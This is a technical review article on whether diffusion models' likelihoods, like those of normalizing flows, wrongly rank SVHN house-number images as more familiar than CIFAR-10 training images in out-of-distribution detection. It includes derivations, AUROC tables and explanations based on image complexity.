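# Diffusion models as out-of-distribution detectors, and whether their likelihoods fail as those of flows do

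## Likelihoods, diffusion models and the SVHN result

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input comes from the same distribution as a set of familiar data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because a neural network returns an answer for any input of the right shape. A classifier trained only on animals and vehicles will still assign a photograph of a house number to one of its classes, sometimes with high confidence. A detector runs alongside such a system and flags the inputs for which its output shouldn't be trusted. One way to build a detector is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the familiar data well enough to produce new examples, and then compute how probable each input is under that model. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are among the strongest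 generative models for images. Their usefulness as detectors depends partly on whether they share a failure that researchers found in earlier generative models in 2018.

### The low-likelihood test

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, frame OOD detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input x comes from the ID distribution P, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution Q. The detector reduces x to a single score and flags x when the score passes a threshold. Most tests of this type pool many samples, but an OOD detector has to judge a single sample and, in the unsupervised setting, has no examples of Q. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any detector score, even one computed with perfect knowledge of P, there is some Q against which it does no better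 than guessing. An image has thousands of dimensions and the score has one, so under a mild condition one can always construct a Q whose images are distributed differently from those of P but whose scores have the same distribution. Claims that a detector works therefore apply only to particular pairs of datasets.

The obvious score is the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the input. The idea goes back at least to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which used a network for monitoring oil flow in pipelines as its example. Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error, and described a way to measure their novelty. Later researchers took from this work the rule of fitting a density model to the training data and distrusting the main network wherever the density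 is low. The network had few training examples to learn from in those regions. Researchers were still proposing this rule at a workshop panel in 2017, when generative models could already compute likelihoods for whole photographs.

### What the 2018 experiments found

The experiments use several standard image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in a hundred classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrity faces. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits in the same format. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset and SVHN the unfamiliar one.

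Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried the low-likelihood rule on three families of model. Their main subject was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a vector of simple Gaussian noise, and its log-likelihood is the log-density of that vector plus a correction for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x:

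log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

They also trained a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. Its likelihood for an image is the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual pixel values. The third model was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an image into hidden variables and decodes it, and gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

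The Glow results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image. Lower figures mean higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Evaluated on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
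| CIFAR-10 | a uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 15.773 |

The model gave SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. The gap was about 1.08 bits per dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference comes to some 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2^3300 in density. A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, only a third of a bit better than the model trained on CIFAR-10.

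Nalisnick and colleagues plotted histograms of the log-likelihoods to check whether a few extreme images were skewing the averages. The whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 one, and the MNIST distribution was shifted the same way relative to FashionMNIST. The PixelCNN and the VAE produced the same shift on both pairs. A Glow trained on CelebA also gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet by a wide margin, and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by a small one. The effect disappears when the datasets in the original pairs are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood, as out-of-distribution detection requires, and a Glow trained on MNIST does the same with FashionMNIST.

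Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10, and so higher likelihood, throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. When Nalisnick and colleagues split the likelihood into its two terms, the noise density ranked SVHN slightly below CIFAR-10, as it should, and the volume correction more than reversed the order. This suggested that the volume correction was the cause, but a version of Glow whose volume correction is the same for every image still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang also reported the same result for Glow in the same year.

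The table also includes two artificial inputs: random noise, which received by far the worst likelihood, and a blank grey image, which received the best. The likelihood therefore does respond strongly to some kinds of unfamiliar input. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that it reflects low-level pixel statistics more than what the picture shows, and later work developed this idea into several competing explanations.

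The rule can also fail when out-of-distribution images get typical likelihoods rather than high ones. According to *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* (2024), when Nalisnick and colleagues evaluated CelebA faces under a CIFAR-10 model, almost all of the faces had likelihoods in the same range as CIFAR-10 images. Similarly, sixty heads followed by forty tails can have the same probability as an ordinary-looking sequence with the same counts, so no threshold on probability can distinguish them.

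### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Researchers compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarizes a pair of histograms in one number. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random ID input.

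Suppose the detector score is the NLL, and three ID images score 3.0, 3.4 and 3.9, while three OOD images score 3.6, 4.1 and 4.5. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one OOD and one ID image (the exception is 3.6 against 3.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the OOD images score 2.1, 2.4 and 3.1 instead, the OOD image has the higher score in only one pair, 3.1 against 3.0, and the AUROC drops to 1/9, or 0.11.

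An AUROC of 0.09 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN would mean that, in 91% of random pairs with one image from each dataset, the detector ranks the familiar CIFAR-10 image as the more unusual one. This is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the score separates the datasets well but in the wrong direction. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.91 on this pair of datasets. But the reversed rule would also classify random noise as familiar, and it would fail for a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where low likelihood correctly indicates unfamiliar data. Someone who does not know in advance what the unfamiliar data will look like has no basis for choosing between the two rules.

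### How a diffusion model works

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave diffusion models the form that most later detectors use. A fixed process adds Gaussian noise to an image x_0 over T steps, with a small variance β_t at step t. With α_t = 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t for the product of α_1 to α_t, one can jump to any noise level directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

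Here ε is standard Gaussian noise of the same size as the image. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000 and let β_t rise linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The image is almost intact at the first step, but practically nothing of it remains by the last, where √ᾱ_t is about 0.006.

Training consists of guessing the noise. The procedure draws a training image, a random step t and a random ε, forms x_t, and shows the network x_t together with t. The network outputs an estimate ε_θ(x_t, t), and the loss is the squared error:

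L_simple = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

A diffusion model generates a new image by starting from pure noise and applying its network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time.

The noise estimate doubles as an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. For a known x_0, the density of x_t is a Gaussian centred on √ᾱ_t · x_0, and the gradient of its logarithm works out to −ε/√(1 − ᾱ_t). The network cannot know which x_0 and which ε produced the x_t in front of it, so the guess with the smallest squared error is the average of ε over all the possibilities. Averaging the gradients over the same possibilities gives the gradient of the log-density of the noised data as a whole. Hence

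s_θ(x_t, t) = −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

and a denoiser that has learned its task well points, at each noise level, in the direction in which noised training data become denser.

### Two routes to a likelihood

The first route is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that the log-likelihood cannot fall below. Ho and colleagues derived it by comparing each denoising step of the model with the true reversal of the matching noising step. Both are Gaussian, and each comparison reduces to a weighted denoising error:

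−log p(x_0) ≤ Σ_t w_t · E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + terms for the two ends of the process

If the variance of each denoising step equals β_t, one of the two choices Ho and colleagues tried, the weight is w_t = β_t / (2α_t(1 − ᾱ_t)). With their noise schedule, w_t is about 0.27 at the second of the thousand steps and 0.01 at the last, so the bound weights an error at the faintest noise far more heavily than an equal error at strong noise. The training loss L_simple drops these weights, which shifts training towards the harder task of denoising badly corrupted images. Ho and colleagues found that this gave better pictures and slightly worse likelihoods. They also found that most of the bits in their models' encoding of an image described details too fine for people to see.

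Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, write the same bound in a form that does not depend on the schedule between its endpoints. They measure the noise level by λ = log(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)), the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and obtain

−ELBO(x) = ½ ∫ E ‖ε − ε_θ‖² dλ + c

where c does not depend on the network. On this scale every noise level counts equally, and the common training losses differ from the bound only in the weight they give to each λ. To evaluate the ELBO of a single test image, one adds noise at many levels, measures how badly the network guesses the noise, and adds up the errors.

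The second route avoids the bound. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, treated the noising steps as a continuous random process and showed that a deterministic path exists alongside it, with the same distribution of images at every moment. This path is the probability-flow ODE. For noising of the type above it takes the form

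dx/dt = −½ β(t) · [x + s_θ(x, t)]

Following the equation from t = 0 to T carries an image to a definite point x_T in noise space, with no randomness involved. The log-likelihood is then

log p(x_0) = log π(x_T) + ∫ div v(x_t, t) dt

where π is the Gaussian noise density, v is the right-hand side of the ODE, and its divergence measures how fast the path spreads or compresses nearby points. Term for term this is the flow formula, a noise density plus a volume correction, with the correction accumulated continuously along the path. The result is exact up to the error of the numerical solver, which must run the network many times. On CIFAR-10, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues obtained 3.28 bits per dimension for a model of the type that Ho and colleagues had trained, whose bounds were 3.70 and 3.75 depending on the loss, though the bounds refer to discrete pixel values and the ODE figures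 to pixels with uniform noise added. Their best diffusion model reached 2.99, against 3.35 for Glow.

The two routes do not generally measure the same distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the distribution generated by the random denoising process, whose likelihood can only be bounded, from the one generated by the ODE. The two distributions are the same when the network's output is exactly the score of some diffusion process that ends in the assumed noise distribution. A trained network meets that condition only approximately, so anyone who reports "the likelihood" of a diffusion model has to specify which distribution it refers to.

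### Why the failure might or might not carry over

There were good reasons to expect diffusion models to fail as flows and VAEs had. Through the probability-flow ODE, a diffusion model is a continuous normalizing flow, and its likelihood has the same two terms as Glow's. It is also related to the VAE through the ELBO (Kingma and Gao describe it as a special case of a deep VAE), and the VAE had failed on SVHN too. The ELBO gives weight to low noise levels, which makes it sensitive to fine pixel detail, and Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that such detail was the source of the problem. Better likelihoods on CIFAR-10 test images do not rule out this failure, because they only measure how the model scores images similar to its training data.

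Diffusion models' likelihoods might not fail as those of flows do, because the two are trained differently. Glow is trained to maximize the likelihood of its training images directly, and the volume term in that likelihood grows as the model becomes more sensitive to small changes in the input. A diffusion model is trained to denoise. Song, Murray and colleagues point out that lowering the denoising loss does not necessarily raise the likelihood unless the noise levels are weighted in a particular way, and even then their guarantee covers the random process and not the ODE. L_simple also puts much of the training weight on heavily noised images, where fine texture has vanished and only the broad layout of a scene remains. A network trained to recover the outlines of animals and vehicles might plausibly make larger errors when denoising house numbers.

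Theory did not settle the matter. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) notes that, when the score network is imperfect, the usual training loss is not guaranteed to bound the gap between the data distribution and the ODE's distribution, and it describes the behaviour of the ODE likelihood as "not well understood". This applies even to data like the training set. Theory offers even less assurance for SVHN images, because the training loss averages only over noised CIFAR-10 images and does not directly constrain the network's output on noised SVHN images.

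## A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) compared the likelihoods that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives to CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. They used Improved DDPM, a refinement of Ho and colleagues' model for which OpenAI published code and trained networks. They took the published CIFAR-10 network, trained another on SVHN with the same settings, and used the code's default likelihood calculation, which returns the negative ELBO and, by their count, runs the network 1,000 times per image. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, the AUROC was 0.091, so the diffusion model fails in the same direction as Glow, PixelCNN and the VAE.

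Heng and colleagues' histograms for this pair use the training images of both datasets. The network therefore assigned lower likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on than to the SVHN house numbers, which were not in its training data.

### Twelve pairs of datasets

The same experiment covered twelve pairs of datasets. Each row of the table is a familiar dataset and each column is an unfamiliar one. Textures contains close-up photographs of surfaces.

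| Familiar | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CelebA | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.521 | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.609 |
| SVHN | 0.990 | 0.992 | – | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| CelebA | 0.814 | 0.786 | 0.105 | – | 0.809 |

The average of 0.689 is mediocre, but few dataset pairs score near it. Detection is nearly perfect when the model is trained on SVHN, but when SVHN is the out-of-distribution dataset, the detector usually scores its images as more typical of the training data than images from the training dataset itself.

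A random SVHN image has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image 90.9% of the time (1 − 0.091) under the CIFAR-10 model, and 99.0% of the time under the SVHN model. Training on house numbers instead of animals and vehicles therefore raised the figure by only about eight percentage points. The SVHN model's 0.990 is weak evidence that it has learned to recognise house numbers, because a score that always ranked SVHN higher would do just as well on that pair. Under the CelebA model, SVHN images also have higher likelihoods than CelebA images in 89.5% of pairs.

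Training does affect the likelihoods, and the effect is easier to see when comparing datasets other than SVHN. A random CelebA face has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image in 43% of pairs under the CIFAR-10 model, and in 81% under the CelebA model. Each model therefore usually assigns the higher likelihood to the image from its own training dataset, though only narrowly for the CIFAR-10 model. The likelihood seems to combine something the model learned about its training data with an advantage that some kinds of image have under any of these models. For SVHN, that advantage is large enough to outweigh what the model learned.

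The first row also shows the less obvious kind of failure, in which unfamiliar images get ordinary likelihoods. The CIFAR-10 model scores between 0.52 and 0.61 against CIFAR-100, CelebA and Textures. Reversing the rule would fix the SVHN result but push all of these scores below 0.5.

### Whether the bound is to blame

Heng and colleagues measured the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-likelihood. In principle this bound could be looser for CIFAR-10 photographs than for SVHN images, and that alone could reverse the order of the two datasets' likelihoods. A likelihood computed with the probability-flow ODE would not have this problem.

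Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, plotted the NLLs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN again had lower NLLs, and so higher likelihoods. They report no AUROC for this experiment, since they use it only to motivate computing likelihoods on learned features instead. They describe using the probability-flow ODE to compute likelihoods for their feature model, and presumably did the same for the image plot. If so, a loose bound can't explain SVHN's higher likelihoods.

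### The denoising errors themselves

Both likelihoods depend on how the network denoises, and two groups have examined its errors directly. In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell (2023) plotted the average loss at each noise level. Their CIFAR-10 model had a higher loss on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN at every noise level. Their SVHN model also had a higher loss on CIFAR-10, with a wider gap. On greyscale images, a model trained on FashionMNIST had a lower loss on MNIST digits at low noise levels, but a lower loss on FashionMNIST at higher levels.

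Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, found the same inversion with separately trained networks and squared errors. CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CIFAR-100 against SVHN were the two most strongly inverted of their twelve benchmark pairs. They also worked out how a denoiser can do better on images it never trained on. Write e(D, A) for the mean squared error of denoiser D on dataset A at a fixed noise level. Let D_C be the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10 and D_S the ideal denoiser for SVHN. Then

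e(D_C, SVHN) − e(D_C, CIFAR) = [e(D_S, SVHN) − e(D_C, CIFAR)] + E‖D_C − D_S‖²

where the last average runs over noised SVHN images. To derive this, one splits the error of D_C on an SVHN image into the error of D_S and the difference between the two predictions. The cross term averages to zero because D_S predicts the mean of all the clean SVHN images that could have produced the noisy one.

The last term is the penalty for using a denoiser trained on the wrong dataset, and it is never negative. The bracket compares how hard each dataset is to denoise with its own denoiser, and it can be positive or negative. Javid and colleagues estimated both terms with trained networks and found that the penalty cancelled only 18% to 51% of the advantage SVHN had from being easier to denoise. The CIFAR-10 network therefore denoised SVHN better than it denoised CIFAR-10, though not as well as a network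 trained on SVHN would have.

In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued, to the contrary, that a model's denoising error is guaranteed to be larger, on average, for unfamiliar data than for familiar data. The inequality behind their argument, e(D_C, SVHN) ≥ e(D_S, SVHN), compares two denoisers on the same images. A detector compares one denoiser's errors on different images, which the inequality does not constrain.

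### A reported AUROC of 0.941

Goodier and Campbell's AUROCs are hard to reconcile with their own loss curves. They trained a DDPM on absolute error (L1) instead of squared error, and weighted the loss by 0.5 + t/T, so that the noisiest level counts three times as much as the cleanest. They took 1,000 test images from each dataset and averaged each image's weighted loss over 100 noise levels. This full loss was the baseline for a ratio that corrects for image complexity. Used on its own as a detection score, it gave AUROCs of 0.941 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.784 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

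If high loss marks an image as unfamiliar, an AUROC of 0.941 requires SVHN images to have higher losses than CIFAR-10 images in about 94% of pairs. But the CIFAR-10 losses are higher on average at every noise level, so any weighted average with positive weights is also higher for CIFAR-10. There is little room for a few CIFAR-10 images with enormous losses to raise the average without affecting most pairs, because even a network that always output zero would have an L1 error of only about 0.80 per pixel, the average absolute value of standard Gaussian noise.

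The simplest explanation is that the score was reversed for this pair, so that low loss counted as unfamiliar. The AUROC in the usual direction would then be 1 − 0.941 = 0.059, close to the 0.091 that Heng and colleagues found. This is an inference from the published curves, because Goodier and Campbell's main text gives a sign convention for their ratio but not for the whole loss. Their other pair doesn't show which direction they used, because the FashionMNIST curves cross. Its AUROC of 0.784 is plausible in the usual direction if the noisy levels, where MNIST has the higher loss, get extra weight. If the score was reversed, the AUROC in the usual direction would be 0.216, which is also plausible because MNIST has the lower loss at the clean end.

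### A reported AUROC of 0.545

The most recent diffusion NLL figures for this pair are in Javid and colleagues' benchmark, which lists 0.545 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.635 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. If these were right, the likelihood would be nearly uninformative in both directions, and the inversion would be gone. The whole NLL row matches to three decimal places one that Shoushtari and colleagues published in October 2025, and Javid and colleagues say they follow the earlier protocol, so the two papers report the same measurement.

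Like Heng and colleagues, Shoushtari and colleagues computed the NLL with OpenAI's improved-diffusion code, but their networks came from EDM, a different training framework that Tero Karras and colleagues introduced in 2022. They used 500 test images from each dataset. At that sample size, an AUROC near 0.5 varies by about 0.02 by chance, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between 0.545 and 0.091.

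Several things suggest a problem with the calculation:

- The value for SVHN against CIFAR-10 is 0.635, where Heng and colleagues found 0.990. Glow also gets this direction right. For CelebA against SVHN the two groups report 0.753 and 0.105.
- The EDM networks that Javid and colleagues tested had lower denoising errors on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. The ELBO is a weighted sum of such errors, so a likelihood computed from these networks ought to be inverted as well.
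- Shoushtari and colleagues also tried subtracting each image's compressed file size from its NLL, and this changed none of their twelve AUROCs by more than 0.02. In Heng and colleagues' experiments the same subtraction took CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.091 to 0.921. For it to make so little difference, either the NLLs must have varied far more than normal from image to image, or the two quantities were in different units.

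A mismatch between network and code would explain all of this. The improved-diffusion code gives its networks a numbered timestep, while the EDM networks in Javid and colleagues' experiments take the noise strength itself. Code written for one can run on the other but return meaningless error values unless someone converts between the two conventions. Shoushtari and colleagues' appendix doesn't mention the conversion, but they may well have done it, so the mismatch is also an inference. Either way, the 0.545 is poor evidence that newer diffusion models avoid the problem.

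Apart from that row, the measurements agree that diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. They come from four groups and consist of one AUROC, one plot of likelihoods and two sets of denoising errors. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 0.091 is the only AUROC from a likelihood calculation in which the network and code clearly belong together. The result for CelebA against SVHN also comes only from that paper.

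### Choices that change the number

"The likelihood of a diffusion model" covers a family of calculations, and published AUROCs are comparable only when the choices behind them match.

The weights on the noise levels matter most when the loss curves of two datasets cross. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, emphasising faint noise favours the digits and emphasising strong noise favours the clothing, so the weighting alone can determine which dataset looks familiar. The curves that Goodier and Campbell plotted for CIFAR-10 against SVHN do not cross, so changing the weights can alter the gap between the datasets' average scores but can't put those averages in the right order.

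The ELBO contains squared errors because it compares Gaussian distributions, so replacing them with absolute errors (L1) gives a sum that is no longer a bound on the log-likelihood. A network trained with L1 also learns to predict the median of the possible noise values instead of their mean, and only the mean gives the score, which is the gradient of the noisy data's log-density.

The bound and the ODE treat pixel values differently. Pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the usual ELBO calculation assigns a probability to each whole number, so the NLL can't fall below zero. The ODE gives a density over continuous values, which has no upper limit. Researchers normally add uniform noise one pixel level wide before computing the density (dequantization), which puts an upper limit on the average density. Without the noise, images with large flat areas could receive extremely high densities,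 which would probably widen SVHN's lead.

The ELBO is an average over random noise, so estimating it from few noise draws adds scatter that pulls any AUROC towards 0.5. Heng and colleagues ran the network 1,000 times per image, and Goodier and Campbell ran it 100 times for the whole loss. Results on faces also depend on the resizing method, because CelebA photographs have to be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels before a CIFAR-10 model can process them. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are already that size.

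The choice with the largest effect is whether the test has one side or two. A two-sided test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses such a score, based on an earlier proposal by Nalisnick and colleagues, for models that build an image up through several resolutions:

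h(x) = | −log p(x) − H |

H is the entropy of the model's distribution, which is the average NLL of images drawn from the model. The paper uses its likelihood bound in place of log p(x), and reports significant gains on a test that includes SVHN. These gains are possible even if the model assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, because the two-sided score ignores whether an image's NLL is above or below H.

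A simple calculation shows how much this can do. Suppose the log-likelihoods of the familiar and unfamiliar images are both Gaussian with the same spread, and that H sits at the familiar average. If the one-sided AUROC is a, the two-sided one works out to

a² + (1 − a)²

A two-sided test changes the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.83 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and from 0.990 to 0.98 for the reverse. A paper could therefore report a respectable number in both directions without changing the model. But the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA would fall from 0.574 to 0.51, because a two-sided test can't separate datasets whose likelihoods overlap. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) gives an example in which a two-sided typicality score, computed with a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, rated some CelebA faces as very familiar.

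## Why simple images receive high density

A model trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images, yet it never seems to generate a house number. Both can be true because a likelihood is a density. How often the model generates a kind of image depends on that kind's probability mass, which is density multiplied by volume, and in thousands of dimensions the volumes occupied by different kinds of image can differ enormously.

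### Density and probability mass

Suppose the familiar data come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The unfamiliar data come from a Gaussian with the same centre and a variance of 0.25 in each dimension, so they are half as spread out. The detector uses the true density of the familiar data, which rules out any error in the model:

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − (3072/2) · log 2π

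Only the squared length ‖x‖² varies from point to point. It averages 3,072 for the familiar data and 768 for the unfamiliar data, so the unfamiliar points score higher by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats on average. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) This difference is 0.54 bits per dimension, half the gap that Nalisnick and colleagues found between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow. Scores for the familiar data have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so practically every unfamiliar point scores higher than every familiar one, and the AUROC is practically 0.

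Yet almost none of the familiar data lie where the unfamiliar data do, because the length of a high-dimensional Gaussian vector barely varies. Familiar points lie about 55.4 ± 0.7 from the centre, and unfamiliar points about 27.7. The familiar distribution's density is e^1152 times higher near the smaller radius, but a ball with half the radius has only 2^−3072, or about e^−2129, times the volume. The familiar distribution therefore puts only roughly e^1152 × e^−2129 = e^−977 of its mass there. Density is highest at the centre itself, where samples almost never fall. The uniform grey image that got the best likelihood from Glow may also lie in a region of high density that contains almost no samples.

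Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found regions like this in trained diffusion models. They started from a partly noised image and followed an equation that steers towards the densest clean image compatible with it. The equation finds that image almost exactly for Gaussian data and only approximately otherwise. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples they used for comparison had a higher likelihood than the steered images at any noise level they tried. In models of larger images, steering gave blank images from a high noise level, blurry pictures from a low one, and cartoon-like drawings from a moderate one, even though the training data contained no cartoons.

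Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces that the model had not trained on. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the correlation between log-likelihood and PNG file size was −0.97, with smaller files getting higher likelihoods. That figure probably overstates the relationship among ordinary photographs, because the set held 192 images at each of seven blur strengths, and the heavily blurred copies widen the range of file sizes and likelihoods.

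### A shared ranking from simple to complex

The same pattern appears among the images of a single dataset. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by the density they received from Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model and iGPT, which predicts an image piece by piece as a language model predicts text. For every model, the images with the highest density had smooth backgrounds and large even areas, while those with the lowest density were busy and textured.

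Lu and colleagues compared rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The diffusion model's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with that of PixelCNN++ and 0.75 with that of iGPT. They also ranked the images by JPEG file size, smallest first, which requires no trained network. This ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the diffusion model's, 0.90 with that of PixelCNN++ and 0.73 with that of iGPT. A ranking by a cruder measure of simplicity, based on the differences between neighbouring pixels, had a lower correlation with the diffusion model's, 0.49.

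The diffusion model in this experiment was trained on ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, not on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to fit. The model's close agreement with PixelCNN++ therefore can't come from shared training images, though the two datasets contain similar kinds of photograph. The exception was DINOv2, which learns image features and doesn't generate images. Its ranking of the enlarged CIFAR-10 images was almost unrelated to the generative models' rankings. On ImageNet photographs, which are closer to the resolution it was built for, its ranking agreed moderately with the diffusion model's.

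A model may be right to give simple images higher density. Smooth images take few bits under any good compression scheme, and the true density of CIFAR-10 may well be higher for an aeroplane against a clear sky than for a cluttered street. This ranking causes problems for OOD detection because it extends to images unlike the training data, so some detectors correct the likelihood using the image's compressed size.

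If the models learned the ranking from the simple images in their training set, removing those images should weaken it. Lu and colleagues retrained iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow on the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest densities, which are the most complex. They then trained each model on only the lowest-density image, which was the same for all three. They did not retrain the diffusion model. The table gives the correlation between each new ranking of the test images and the ranking from the fully trained model, at two points in training.

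| Model | Trained on the most complex tenth | Trained on one complex image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.03 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Glow | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.48 |

iGPT has no such ranking before training and acquires nearly all of it from one complicated photograph. Glow has part of it from the start, so its architecture must contribute. PixelCNN++ keeps the ranking when trained on the complex tenth but loses it with a single image. In that case it ranked the test images largely by how closely their colours and textures resembled the training photograph.

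Lu and colleagues do not determine the cause. One plausible reason is that a model trained on even a busy photograph learns that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a smooth image fits that pattern better than the photograph does. These experiments did not test whether a diffusion model trained on one image would behave like iGPT or like PixelCNN++.

### Noise too faint to see

Nalisnick and colleagues had offered a mathematical explanation in 2018. They approximated the log-density of a flow by a second-order expansion around an average image. The expected difference between an unfamiliar dataset q and the familiar dataset p is then

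E_q[log p(x)] − E_p[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[ H · (Σ_q − Σ_p) ]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density and the Σs are the covariances of the two datasets. With further simplifications, the comparison depends only on the variance of each colour channel. SVHN varies less than CIFAR-10 around a similar average, so it should get the higher likelihood.

Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation by adding faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images. The noise raised the pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10, so the explanation predicts that SVHN will still receive higher density. But Glow gave the noisy SVHN images lower density than CIFAR-10 images. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the reported rise in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 of the 255 steps between black and white.

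The size of the effect makes sense in terms of compression. Random noise of that strength has an entropy of about 2.7 bits per pixel value, and no model can predict it. In 2018, Glow encoded clean SVHN images at only 2.39 bits per dimension. SVHN's advantage therefore depends on its images being smooth almost to the single grey level. The experiment rules out the channel variances as the explanation, but not necessarily the general formula above. If the log-density curves very sharply in the directions of fine pixel noise, H is large there and a tiny change in covariance can have a large effect.

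In a flow, the volume term largely determines how images rank by likelihood. Lu and colleagues found that Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term and 0.588 with the noise density. They suggest that the noise density varies little because Gaussian vectors in high dimensions all have nearly the same length. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) reports a more direct experiment, in which CIFAR-10 images were simplified by averaging neighbouring pixels and made more complex by adding noise. Both the volume term and the noise density rose as the images became simpler. A diffusion model's ODE likelihood has the same two terms, but these experiments covered only flows.

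### Local dimension and the dual-threshold detector

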